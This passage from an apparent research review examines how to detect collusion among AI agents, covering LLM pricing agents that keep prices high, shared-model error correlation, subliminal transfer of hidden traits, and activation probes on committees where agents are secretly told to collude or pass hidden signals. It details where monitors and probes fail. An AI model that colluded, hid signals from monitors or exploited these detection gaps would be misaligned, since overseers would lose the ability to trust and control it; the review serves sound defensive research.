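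Mixing models did not reliably lower prices. The average profit gain was 31% in mixed markets and 40% in single-model markets, a difference that could easily be chance. Lee reports that only the market with one of each model was significantly less collusive than the single-model markets, but this result was not significant after correcting for the number of mixed markets tested (p = 0.117).

The finding most relevant to the dispute about punishment is that sellers became less likely to cut their own price after a rival newly undercut them. In rounds 2 to 30, Claude and Gemini sellers did so in the next round a little over half the time, compared with only 18% and 22% of the time, respectively, after round 30. Yet undercutting could be very profitable. If three sellers charge the monopoly price, the fourth can raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 by charging 1.50.

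These sellers therefore seem to keep prices high without much punishment. They may avoid undercutting because the early rounds led them to expect a price war, even though their rivals would no longer start one, or they may repeat a price that seems to work. Lee did not force the undercuts, and the figures combine all the markets in which each model appeared, including ones that never settled. Forcing a price cut in a settled market where every seller is Claude would give a clearer answer.

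The starting prices point to a common cause, because every Gemini seller in every run opened at exactly 3.00 and every Claude seller at exactly 2.50 before seeing a rival's price. In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, the price then stayed at 3.00, and each seller earned less than half of what it would have under competition.

The agents described that price as a stable cooperative equilibrium. DeepSeek agents also described their final price as tacit collusion, even in the half of their runs where it was close to the competitive level. An auditor who relied on the written plans would have accused competing sellers of collusion and judged other sellers' scheme successful when it was losing them money.

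### A graph made of rules

Sellers can also keep prices up by dividing the market. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents for competing firms chose how much of several products to make, and prices depended on the total supply, a setup called Cournot competition. Without exchanging messages, the agents came to specialise in different products, which left each with less competition.

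Market division looks much like division of labour. Lee notes that each firm withdrew from the product its rival could make more cheaply, which sensible competitors would also do to some extent. A provenance graph would show who made what, but an investigator would have to calculate how much the firms would specialise under competition alone and check whether they specialised more than that.

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) used this setting to test ways of preventing collusion. They compared markets with no controls, markets where the agents' prompts prohibited collusion, and markets with what they call a governance graph. Each condition had 90 runs, with pairs of agents using the same model or different ones.

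A governance graph is a public set of rules. Its points are legal states a firm can be in, such as "in good standing" or "under sanction", and its arrows are the permitted moves between them. One program examines public market results for evidence of coordination, and another applies whatever penalty or route back to good standing the rules allow. The graph is not a dependency graph, because its arrows don't record that any agent affected another. A separate log records what the system did.

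In this test, the rules and penalties lowered the average score on the study's collusion scale from 3.1 without controls to 1.8, and reduced the share of runs with severe collusion from 50% to 5.6%. The prohibition in the prompt made no reliable difference.

This result supports enforcement, but it provides little evidence about whether a graph can detect coordination, because the evidence came from market results. The study's main outcomes also measure market structure, so the agents might partly have learned to avoid behaviour that the system could penalise. To help rule this out, researchers could test whether customers also got lower prices, or whether the firms found another way to restrict competition.

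### RealPage and the shared supplier

A graph is more useful when sellers are connected through something other than the public price. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In late 2022 and early 2023, renters filed a series of class actions against RealPage and about 50 of the largest US apartment owners and operators. As Strupp (2026) reports in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, the suits alleged that the software enabled landlords to collude to raise rents.

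Landlords gave RealPage confidential information about their own properties, and the company allegedly used it to help set the rents of competing landlords. If Landlord A's data included the rents its tenants agreed to pay, which may differ from the advertised rents, a provenance graph would have an arrow from A's records to RealPage's software, another from the software to the rent it recommended to Landlord B, and a third from that recommendation to the rent B charged. A graph of communication among the landlords alone might have no arrows.

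The graph would identify the supplier, the private data and the landlords involved, which an investigator needs to narrow a search. It would not show that rents rose as a result. An investigator could test whether A's data affected B's recommendation by running the software again without that data. The investigator would need further evidence to establish whether B followed the recommendation and whether the landlords understood that their competitors were doing the same.

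An investigator would also need the supplier's records, since a renter or a rival landlord sees only the advertised rents. The alleged link among landlords was widespread enough to be worth looking for. North Carolina's attorney general alleged that landlords used RealPage to set rents for about a third of one- and two-bedroom apartments in the Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham areas, according to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*.

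Much of the litigation has ended in settlements, so the courts have not fully tested these allegations. In May 2026, a federal judge in North Carolina approved a settlement between RealPage and the US Department of Justice. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing, but it must stop using confidential information to help landlords set rents. The settlement removes the graph's arrows that carry one landlord's private data into another's recommendation. WSOC-TV reported at the time that North Carolina's own case was continuing.

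In October 2026, a federal court in Tennessee gave final approval to class settlements worth about $360 million (Monterose, 2026, *Judge Gives Final OK To $360M In RealPage Class Deals*). The District of Columbia had also announced settlements worth $9.3 million with two more landlords (Law360, *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case*).

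## Copies of one model that behave alike without contact

The landlords who used RealPage had a supplier in common. AI agents often do too, because many run on copies of one language model. Copies have the same weights, so they tend to make the same mistakes and break ties in the same way. Their shared training is a common cause that can make agents act alike even if they have never exchanged a message or watched the same market.

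### A match rate of 36% without a message

Suppose two agents each pick one of 100 options. If both choose independently and have no favourites, they match 1% of the time. Now suppose both run on a model that picks one particular option with probability 0.6 and spreads its other choices evenly over the remaining 99. The probability of a match is

0.6² + 99 × (0.4/99)² ≈ 0.36.

An auditor who expected 1% would think the agents were communicating. The independence test from the briefing example avoids this mistake if the auditor uses the rate at which each agent actually picks the favourite. Each picks it 60% of the time, so if they choose independently, both should pick it 36% of the time, which matches the observed rate.

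But the test goes wrong again if the favourite changes from task to task. Suppose the agents work through 100 tasks and the model favours a different option on each. Over the whole set, each agent picks every option about 1% of the time, so the test predicts matches on 1% of tasks, but the agents match on 36%. As with the urgent flag, the excess disappears once the auditor looks at each task separately. However, the auditor then needs to know how often the model would pick each option on each task, and a log with one run per task doesn't contain this information.

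### Focal points

Agents can also make the same choice because each tries to predict the other's. Suppose two people win a prize if they name the same number from 1 to 100 without talking. Many choose 1, 50 or 100, because these numbers stand out and each person expects the other to notice them. The economist Thomas Schelling described such choices in 1960, and they are now known as focal points.

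*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more than 20 language models can coordinate without communicating. It used 28 multiple-choice questions that other researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The options in one question are Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening. Under the "pick" instruction, the model chooses an option. Under "coordinate", it earns points only if it chooses the same option as another language model.

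The score is the probability that two randomly chosen answers match, multiplied by the number of options. If *n*<sub>j</sub> of the *n* answers chose option *j*, and there are *k* options,

score = *k* × Σ<sub>j</sub> *n*<sub>j</sub>(*n*<sub>j</sub> − 1) / (*n*(*n* − 1)).

A score of 1 is chance. On a question with five options, 5 means that all the answers were the same.

| Questions and instruction | People | Llama models | Qwen models |
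|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

The models match often, mostly because they give much the same answers whether or not they need to match. More than 80% of their matching above chance was already present under "pick", which did not mention a partner, compared with about 15% for people. People choose what they like when they are alone and look for something obvious when they need to match.

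One question offers a choice between winning champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing. The models matched slightly more often on this question when they weren't trying to, scoring 2.80 under "pick" and 2.71 when trying to coordinate. When trying to coordinate, they mostly chose chocolate, while people overwhelmingly chose money and scored 4.33.

More reasoning didn't help. When GPT-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, reasoned for longer, it often wrote elaborate arguments and then chose the first option on the list. This would work if both copies saw the options in the same order, but the experiment used three different orders.

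The table combines answers from three Llama models in one column and two Qwen models in the other, so it doesn't measure exact copies, which would probably match more often. Mixing the families lowered the scores. On the Nottingham questions, people coordinated clearly better than a pool of Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss models. Aharon and colleagues write that people also did better on these questions than models from a single family, but in the table the Llama models did better than people.

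### Mistakes in common

Models from different companies also resemble one another, and their mistakes are the best evidence of this, since two accurate models will usually agree just because the answer is correct. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) therefore measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On a set of 12,032 questions, pairs drawn from 349 models did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set, with 71 models, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% expected by chance.

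Agreeing more often than random choice would predict is weak evidence that training matters, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and would also attract people who had never met. The differences between pairs are better evidence. On the larger set, Kim and colleagues estimate that a shared developer added 6.6 percentage points to a pair's agreement and a shared base architecture added 7.6. More accurate models also agreed more on their mistakes, even after accounting for these factors.

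Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure similarity with a score called CAPA, which subtracts the agreement that two independent models of the same accuracy would have:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each get 80% of a set of four-option questions right. If their answers are independent, both are right 64% of the time, and both choose the same wrong answer 0.2 × 0.2 × ⅓ = 1.3% of the time, so their expected agreement is about 65%. If they actually agree on 74% of the questions, CAPA is (0.74 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.25. The full version also uses the probability each model gives every option, so it distinguishes a confident answer from a near tie.

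Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. The two studies support each other on this point, but both drew heavily on the same public leaderboard and predate the current generation of models.

Shared mistakes matter most when one model checks another's work. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 models without access to the correct answers. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, and the correlation between marks and similarity averaged 0.84. After controlling for each model's accuracy, the correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. One large Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice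 version of the questions (51% against 41%).

In the briefing team, for example, the checker runs on a copy of the writer's model, so it will tend to approve the errors the writer tends to make. The two would fail together more often than expected by chance, and no message or urgent flag would explain it.

### A preference for owls, passed on through numbers

Training can also make models alike in ways nobody can see in the training data. Developers often train one model, the student, on text written by another, the teacher. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can pick up a teacher's preferences from text unrelated to those preferences, an effect called subliminal learning.

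*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes the main experiment. A teacher model instructed to love owls wrote sequences of numbers. The researchers filtered out anything that referred to the trait and trained a student model on the rest, and the student came to prefer owls too. The effect also occurs when the teacher writes code or step-by-step reasoning.

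A provenance graph could record one arrow from the teacher to the numbers and another from the numbers to the student, but it would not show that the student had picked up the teacher's preference for owls. Reading the numbers would not reveal this either. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues asked other language models to examine the data and also showed it to a model as examples in a prompt, but neither method revealed the trait.

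Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain the effect. Under suitable conditions, if the student and teacher start with the same weights, training the student to imitate the teacher on any task moves the student's weights in a direction consistent with the teacher's change. For example, suppose a model has only two weights, *a* and *b*, where *a* is its liking for owls and *a* + *b* is the number it writes. Both models start with *a* = *b* = 0. Someone then raises the teacher's *a* to 1, so the teacher writes 1 instead of 0.

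The student is trained only to write 1. Standard training changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the output, so it raises *a* and *b* equally until both are 0.5. This gives the student half the teacher's preference for owls, although owls never appeared in its training data.

The result could be the opposite for a student built differently. If its number is *b* − *a*, the same training gives *b* = 0.5 and *a* = −0.5, so the student likes owls less than before.

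With millions of weights, let Δ<sub>T</sub> be the teacher's change and Δ<sub>S</sub> the student's first small step. The theorem's conclusion is that

Δ<sub>S</sub> · Δ<sub>T</sub> ≥ 0,

so the student does not move against the teacher. This is a guarantee about direction only. The student could still pick up almost nothing, and the theorem doesn't cover everything that happens over thousands of training steps.

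Experiments on real models are consistent with this. Blank and colleagues found that an instruction to love an animal has nearly the same effect as adding a steering vector, one fixed list of numbers, to the model's activations. The student learns a similar vector. When they removed the vector from the teacher as it wrote the numbers for the student, nearly all of the transfer disappeared. Hadley and Gultepe added random noise to the weights before making the teacher and student from them, and the transfer became 1.9 times as strong in one model and 1.3 times as strong in another. Noise should have weakened the transfer if the numbers had carried a meaningful hint, such as extra nines because cats have nine lives. The hidden signal therefore seems to depend on accidental quirks that the teacher and student share.

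### How far the effect reaches

The effect is real but can be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied students trained with LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. The effect depended heavily on the size of the add-on, called its rank, and on the prompt. One student named wolves in 50% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 13% with no system prompt, compared with 9% for the original model. The effect disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the weights.

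Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find transfer with all the weights in training, though in a much smaller model. They also found some transfer between models that had started from different weights. Cloud and colleagues had found none, and their theorem doesn't cover this case. Tang and colleagues trained many students on numbers from biased teachers and counted how many ended up with a stronger preference than every comparison student, whose numbers came from an unbiased model:

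| Teacher and student | Students above every comparison student | Typical rise in preference among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

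The first four rows cover the Pythia models, and the last covers transfer between Pythia and another family, OLMo. The typical rise is the median, in percentage points. The effect therefore does not require a common origin, but it was far stronger with one in this experiment. Most of the models were small, and the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged their general ability.

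Same-model pairs had no consistent advantage when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word. But these probabilities give the student more direct evidence of the preference, since the teacher can assign a higher probability to "bear" even when the word never appears. When Tang and colleagues excluded animal names from the training signal, transfer fell sharply.

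An auditor looking for a hidden trait could compare how often the teacher and the untrained model use each number. In the Pythia models, artificial sequences that matched only the teacher's number frequencies still produced 40% to 92% of the transfer, so the signal can lie partly in those frequencies. The comparison might show that something had changed, though not what the change meant. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites a method that recovers the trait by searching for a prompt that explains the data. But an auditor who tests only for the teacher's known preference could miss a related one, because students sometimes acquire a similar trait instead of the same one (Zhao and Zhong, *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, 2026).

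None of these experiments tested whether agents coordinate, but they suggest how a group of agents could come to share an unusual preference, such as for one supplier's products, without any instruction or message that mentions it. The transfer need not happen during training. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* describes earlier work in which putting the number 087 in a model's prompt could make it favour owls. A message between two running agents might have a similar effect, and its text would look innocent.

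### Adding training to the graph

A defender of the strong claim could reply that the graph is incomplete. If the auditor added a point for the model, with an arrow to every agent that runs on it, the graph would show shared training like any other common cause. The auditor could also record the model's lineage, including the base model, the fine-tuning data and any teacher model that generated those data.

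A dependency graph must include model lineage to be complete, because without it two unconnected copies would wrongly appear independent. But adding lineage as a shared node links every pair of copies in the same way. If 50 agents run on one model, all 1,225 pairs have a common cause. If two of those agents are colluding, they have the same lineage as the others, so adding it doesn't help a detector distinguish them.

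Lineage helps more when the agents' histories differ. If four of the 50 had extra training on text from one teacher, the graph would pick out six pairs, and an auditor could test those four for an unusual preference. This supports the weak claim. The record should also cover what happened during training. OpenAI's agents, for instance, had trained while an earlier message board existed.

Lineage records are often incomplete. Kim and colleagues found two models, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, that chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. They knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two. For comparison, a Llama model that also handles images and a closely related text-only one agreed on 97%. An unrecorded link seems likely, although an error in the leaderboard's data could also explain the result. If there is a link, a graph built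 from public records would omit it, and only the models' matching answers suggested it.

Adding more of the lineage eventually makes the graph less useful. Models from different companies learn from much of the same public text, so if the auditor adds a node for that text, nearly every language model has a common cause with every other. Strictly, the argument from independence then applies only to teams whose models had no training data in common, and few real teams would qualify.

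### Copies run alone as a baseline

Since the graph can't remove the effect of shared training, the auditor has to measure it. The most direct way is to run copies of the agents without contact and see how often they act alike anyway:

1. Choose the behaviour to count before looking at the results, such as picking the same option or skipping the same check.
2. Run each agent alone, many times per task, with the same model version, instructions and tools as in the real job.
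3. Pair the results from separate runs of the same task, and count how often they match.
4. Compare this with how often the real agents matched on those tasks.

In the example with 100 options, copies run alone match 36% of the time. If the real pair worked on 100 tasks, chance would normally produce about 26 to 46 matches. A count of 39 would therefore be unremarkable, but 60 would be strong evidence that something in the real job had made the agents match more often. It wouldn't yet be evidence of collusion, because an approved message could have the same effect. The graph would then help by showing which messages and files could have caused the extra matches.

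The "pick" instruction in Aharon and colleagues' experiment is a rough version of this baseline. On a five-option question, the Llama models' average scores for Amsterdam correspond to match rates of about 40% under "pick" and 45% under "coordinate". An auditor who compared only the 45% with the 20% expected by chance would attribute 25 percentage points to trying to coordinate, when the difference between the two instructions is about 5.

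Isolation is harder when agents depend on one another's work, as the briefing team's writer can't write without the researcher's notes. One solution is to give the writer notes that the researcher produced in a different run of the same task. This gives the writer realistic material but breaks any understanding specific to this pair. Isolation also requires access to the exact model, which the investigators of OpenAI's message board did not have.

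### When similarity should count as coordination

On the definition used here, two copies are coordinating if each chooses the first item on a list because it expects the other to do so, even though no message passes between them. If both choose it out of habit, a common cause fully explains the match, so it does not count as coordination. The actions, the graph and the match rate could be identical in both cases.

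To tell these cases apart, an experimenter could reverse the reward, so that the agents earn points only if their choices differ. Copies following a habit would still match 36% of the time. Copies that take each other into account should move away from the favourite, and if they spread their choices evenly over all 100 options, they would match only 1% of the time. This test requires control over the agents' instructions, but not a record of contact or access to model internals. If the agents didn't adapt, the result would be ambiguous, since an agent might try to avoid its partner's choice and do it badly.

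For an operator, similarity can be harmful whether or not it counts as coordination. Kim and colleagues simulated employers that used language models to rank the same applicants for the same job description, with each employer interviewing its top quarter. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, the figure was around 20%. Some of these rejections are reasonable, because a poorly qualified applicant should do badly with every employer. But if the models make the same mistake about an applicant, the effect on that person is the same as if the employers had shared a blacklist.

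Blocking messages would not help those applicants. The employers would need models that make different mistakes, or a person to check the applicants whom every model rejects. Buying models from several companies may help less than it seems, because in both studies the better models made similar mistakes.

The isolated baseline can also miss a collusive goal that someone has fine-tuned into the weights, because each copy may follow that goal even when it is alone. The copies then match as often in isolation as in the real job, so the comparison shows no excess. An auditor could repeat the test with the model from before the fine-tuning, which should behave differently, but only if the lineage record includes the fine-tuning and the developer has kept the earlier version.

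## Committee votes: reading the agents' internal states instead

An auditor with access to the model can examine its activations, the numbers it computes while it runs, for signs of a collusive goal that running copies alone would miss. Researchers have tried this on simulated committees in which some agents secretly push for the wrong option. Early results looked nearly perfect, but later tests showed that the detectors mostly recognised agents that had been told to collude, including those that refused.

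### From activations to a score for the group

Rose and colleagues trained their probes on committee discussions in which two of the four agents had secret instructions to collude. They recorded each agent's activations at the end of its public messages and rescaled each number in them to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They then used logistic regression to find the weights that best separated the colluders from the honest agents.

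An agent's score is the sum of its rescaled activations, each multiplied by its weight. Suppose a model had only two activations, with weights of 0.8 and 0.6. An agent with activations of 2 and 1 would score 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2, and an agent with activations of −0.5 and 0.5 would score −0.1. Real models have thousands of activations in each layer, but the calculation is the same.

To decide whether anyone in the group is colluding, the auditor has to combine the agents' scores. Suppose four agents score 2.2, 1.8, 0.3 and −0.1. Rose and colleagues compare five methods:

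- *Peak Suspicion* takes the highest score, 2.2.
- *Deception Split* subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest, which gives 2.0 − 0.1 = 1.9.
- *Asymmetry Probe* gives a second classifier the variance of the scores, their range (2.3), their average (1.05) and the Deception Split.
- *Sorted Concatenation* arranges the agents' full activations in order of score and trains a second classifier on the combined list.
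- *Activation Alignment* ignores the scores and measures how similar the agents' activations are, averaged over all pairs.

Peak Suspicion suits a group in which one agent stands out, and Deception Split assumes exactly two colluders. An auditor usually doesn't know how many colluders to expect. Rose and colleagues know of no test that is best for every number of colluders and every strength of signal.

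### Near-perfect scores on NARCBench

NARCBench, the benchmark that Rose and colleagues built, has three tiers:

- *Core* has 50 committee scenarios from 17 fields, such as medical ethics and auditing. Four agents discuss a case for three rounds and then choose between two options. In the collusion version, two of them first agree on a plan in private.
- *Transfer* has six other kinds of task, including code review, stock recommendations and news reporting, with 72 runs in all.
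- *Stego* has 40 runs of a blackjack game. In half of them, two players share information through hidden signals.

The researchers trained the probes on Core and applied them to the other tiers without retraining. For Core itself, they tested each probe on a field that they had left out of its training data. The table gives the AUROC of the worst and best of the five methods:

| Model | Core | Transfer | Stego |
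|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 1.00–1.00 | 0.48–0.88 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.97–1.00 | 0.73–0.93 | 0.99–1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.95–1.00 | 0.58–0.86 | 0.76–1.00 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.91–1.00 | 0.56–0.72 | 0.40–0.99 |

The Transfer figures for GPT-OSS cover only three of the six tasks, because on the others its agents refused to collude or their attempts failed the researchers' checks.

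The best method on each model did extremely well on Core and Stego, but an auditor would have to choose a method before knowing the answers. Activation Alignment was the best of the five methods for GPT-OSS on both Transfer and Stego, but the worst on Transfer for the other three models.

Stego provides the best evidence that probes can catch what a reader misses. Claude Sonnet read the transcripts with examples from Core as a guide and caught only 11 of the 20 games with collusion. Claude models could tell the two kinds of game apart only after seeing examples of the kind of signal involved.

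The results on Transfer are much less useful in practice. With Llama, the best method caught 38% of the colluding groups at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Transfer has only 36 honest runs, so "1%" means no false alarms, and a detector with a true false-alarm rate of 8% could still produce none in 36 runs. Peak Suspicion also fell from 0.84 to 0.51 on Transfer when Rose and colleagues doubled the Qwen groups to eight agents, still with two colluders.

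Rose and colleagues also tested unprompted collusion, using a set-up from Xinrui Shi and colleagues. Two agents had to check each other's work, but a software fault prevented them from sending enough information to do so properly. Agents sometimes accepted the work anyway, so the researchers counted at least one agent as colluding in 229 of 480 rounds. Three of the five methods did no better than chance, while Activation Alignment scored 0.64 and Sorted Concatenation 0.73. The researchers acknowledge that some of these agents may have shown poor judgment instead of colluding.

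*What Do Collusion Probes Read?* reports a similar failure on episodes that Shi and colleagues released. Its probe scored 0.50, while a simple classifier based on word counts scored 0.89 because the agents discussed the collusion openly. Rose and colleagues found explicit collusive reasoning in only 2 of their 229 rounds, but they generated their own episodes and searched only the agents' justifications and later reflections.

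### What else could produce a perfect score

In Core, every colluder had an instruction to collude and no honest agent did. A probe could therefore score perfectly by detecting the instruction, even if it could not detect what the agent had decided to do.

Rose and colleagues tried to rule this out by keeping the instruction out of the requests that agents answered in public. But the instruction was still in each colluder's system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of its context, and a model's activations depend on everything earlier in the context. They also trained a control probe to distinguish two random halves of the honest agents, and it could not. Since neither half had the instruction, this control could not show whether the main probe was detecting the instruction.

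The most informative runs were among those the study discarded. It dropped 14 of the 50 collusion runs because the colluders did not both vote for their target or showed no sign of coordinating. Some agents in these runs ignored the instruction to collude because they found it morally objectionable. These agents had the instruction but did not follow it, so the probe's scores for them would have helped separate the two explanations.

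Results on Core would also overstate how well a communication graph detects collusion. The private exchange occurs in every collusion run and in no honest run, so a complete log of who messaged whom would separate them perfectly. This would fail if honest agents also had private conversations.

### Honest partners, refusers and free agents

*What Do Collusion Probes Read?* fills these gaps. Its two researchers reused the 50 Core scenarios with groups of three to eight agents, all running on Qwen3 14B. The agents discussed each case for four rounds before voting. Some received extra instructions:

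| Type of episode | What the chosen agents received | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Collusion | A secret instruction to push the wrong option, and a private channel | 1,000 |
| Honest coordination | An instruction to check the evidence together, and a private channel | 600 |
| Refusal | The same as colluders, plus a note that they had decided to refuse | 300 |
| Open preference | A preference for the wrong option that they could state openly | 150 |
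| Cost pressure | Nothing private; the chair told everyone that costs favoured the wrong option | 150 |
| Lone deceiver | The collusion instruction, but no partners | 300 |
| Control | Nothing | 700 |
| Free choice | The collusion instruction, with the decision left to each agent | 900 |
| Honest free choice | The honest instruction, with the decision left to each agent | 200 |

The benchmark's stated total of 2,500 committee episodes seems to exclude the controls and the free-choice groups, which bring the total to 4,300. Another 1,476 episodes follow the same plan, but with a review board deciding whether to approve a code change with a hidden flaw.

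The number of colluders ranged from one to all but one of the group, and groups with a single colluder had no private channel. The colluders succeeded, meaning they all voted for the wrong option, in 412 of the 1,000 committee attempts and 316 of the 504 code-review attempts. For the main committee test, the researchers compared all 1,000 attempts with 1,900 innocent episodes (honest coordination, refusal, open preference, cost pressure and control), so a false-alarm rate of 1% means 19 innocent episodes were wrongly flagged. They also tested every probe on scenarios and wordings that were not in its training data.

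### A rule that only counts votes

A detector that runs after the vote can infer the answer from the result. A rule that flagged any vote for the wrong option had an AUROC of 0.990 without using a model. Before the vote, the rule had no votes to check and caught no attempts. Two language models that judged the public discussion also scored lower without the votes, at 0.67 compared with 0.97.

In code review, the same rule still had an AUROC of 0.98 after the decision, but it caught only 15% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate because honest boards sometimes approved flawed changes too. A detector with a high AUROC can therefore still be of little use to an operator.

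The researchers write that NARCBench scores Core after the vote. This may be outdated, because Rose and colleagues describe in their revised paper averaging Core activations over the three rounds of discussion and using the final round only for the other tiers.

Before the vote, the committee results were as follows:

| Detector | Recall at 1% false alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained by Rose and colleagues' method | 6% | 0.78 |
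| Classifier based on word counts | 20% | 0.68 |
| Best language-model judge | 25% | 0.67 |
| Probe trained with refusers and other innocent groups | 86% | 0.99 |
| Probe trained on free choices | 45% | 0.91 |

### Detecting the instruction instead of the decision

A probe trained by Rose and colleagues' method could not tell colluders from refusers. Its AUROC was 0.46, which is no better than chance.

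AcMAS, which Haowen Xu and colleagues introduced in 2026, had the same problem. It flags agents whose activations differ too much from an average of normal messages. Its code isn't public, so the researchers rebuilt the detection step. Their version flagged 88% of colluders, 85% of refusers, 76% of honest coordinators and 19% of control agents. The original might do better, but its flags would be evidence of a decision to collude only if it flagged far fewer refusers.

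Adding refusers and other innocent groups to the training data seemed to solve the problem. The new probe caught 86% of attempts and separated colluders from refusers perfectly. However, it could have made this distinction by detecting the note that told refusers they had decided to refuse.

To test this, the researchers deleted the secret instruction and private messages from each agent's context and ran the same public messages through the model again. The AUROC for separating colluders from refusers fell from 1.00 to 0.61. In code review and with two other models, it fell to between 0.75 and 0.80. The deletion also produced inputs unlike any in the probe's training data, which may explain part of the drop.

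In some episodes, the colluders ignored the instruction, neither making a private deal nor voting for the wrong option. The probe still flagged 59% of these episodes, compared with 90% of those in which the colluders followed the instruction. When the researchers ran the probe as a live alarm, it usually went off in the same round that the instruction arrived.

The same problem affects attempts to name the colluders. To avoid assuming that there are two, the researchers used a scan statistic, which compares each possible set of suspects *C* with everyone else:

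S(*C*) = (average score in *C* − average score outside *C*) / √(1/|*C*| + 1/|others|)

The vertical bars mean the number of agents. In the example with scores of 2.2, 1.8, 0.3 and −0.1, the top agent alone gives 1.33, the top two give 1.90 and the top three give 1.33, so the method selects the top two. On the committee episodes it identified exactly the right agents, but mostly because those agents had the instruction.

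A detector of secret instructions is still useful when an auditor can't see the agents' prompts, for instance after an attacker has slipped an instruction into one of those prompts. An operator who logs the prompts can look for the instruction there. A provenance graph that includes the prompts would show which agents received the instruction, though they may not have followed it.

### How much the public messages leave out

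Rose and colleagues argue for probes because colluders may say nothing incriminating. In 57% of the committee attempts, no colluder publicly argued for the wrong option before the vote. About six in seven of these attempts failed, but an operator would still want to know about them.

To estimate how much collusion any reader of the public messages could detect, the researchers had a language model label which option each message supported, then trained a classifier on every agent's position in every round. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the classifier caught only 5% of collusion attempts and none of those in which the colluders stayed quiet. The best probe of the agents' internal states caught 77% of the attempts in which they stayed quiet.

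The 5% is an upper bound only for detectors that use the positions agents take, although the researchers describe it as a bound on what the public record can reveal. In their own results, the word-count classifier caught 20% of the same attempts and the best language-model judge caught 25%, so the public messages must contain other evidence, perhaps in their tone or choice of arguments.

Even so, text monitors did far worse than the best probe. But the probe had an advantage regardless of how well it read internal states or messages, because its activations came from a context that contained the secret instruction. A word-count classifier given the agents' prompts and private messages caught 49% of attempts.

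### Free choices and goals in the weights

A probe can learn to detect a decision only if agents with the same prompt make different choices. In the free-choice episodes, 1,802 agents joined the collusion and 560 refused. The researchers trained a new probe to separate these two groups. On new scenarios, its AUROC was 0.98 when only agents that both agreed in private and voted for the wrong option were counted as joiners.

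The private messages might explain this result, but the prompt can't. When an agent writes in public, its context often contains its own earlier private message agreeing or refusing to take part. The probe's worst false alarms were on honest coordinators, which suggests that it responds partly to private agreement, regardless of what the agents agreed to do.

When the researchers removed the instruction and private messages, this probe still separated colluders from refusers with an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.61 for the earlier one. They take this as evidence that activations contain the decision. The result supports looking inside a model less than it seems to, because any difference left after the deletion has to come from what the agents wrote. Activations may be a good way to pick up subtle signs in the text, but a better text monitor could in principle find them too. With a looser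 definition of joining, based on votes alone, the probe's AUROC was only 0.62.

Training the probe on more joiners only slightly increased the share of attempts it caught, from about 10% with 160 joiners to 14% with 674. Adding innocent groups to the training data helped more, and eventually raised recall to 45%.

In a second test, the prompts contained no collusion instruction for the probe to detect. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of the model on replies from agents that had colluded, after deleting the secret instruction from the training examples, and another on replies from honest coordinators. Both copies then served on committees with the same honest prompt. In a pilot, agents using the collusive copy voted for the wrong option 96% of the time, while those using the honest copy never did.

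The probe trained with refusers separated the two kinds of agent with an AUROC of 0.995, and the free-choice probe with 0.928. A classifier trained on the words of these same episodes scored 0.807. To exclude obvious clues, the researchers also ran a test using only messages written before any colluder had argued for the wrong option, publicly or privately. The probe trained with refusers still scored 0.970, but the free-choice probe fell to 0.668, with a confidence interval that included chance.

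This is the study's best evidence for reading internal states, and it comes from a case that a dependency graph handles badly. A communication graph would have had the same links whichever copy of the model the agents used. A record of the model's lineage would have shown that someone had fine-tuned it, but not what goal it had learned.

The probe may have detected some other effect of the training, such as the style of the colluders' replies. The test also covers only ten scenarios and one pair of fine-tuned copies. In an earlier study by Gerard Boxo and colleagues, probes did little better than chance at detecting a behaviour trained into the weights, although those probes were trained on more general examples.

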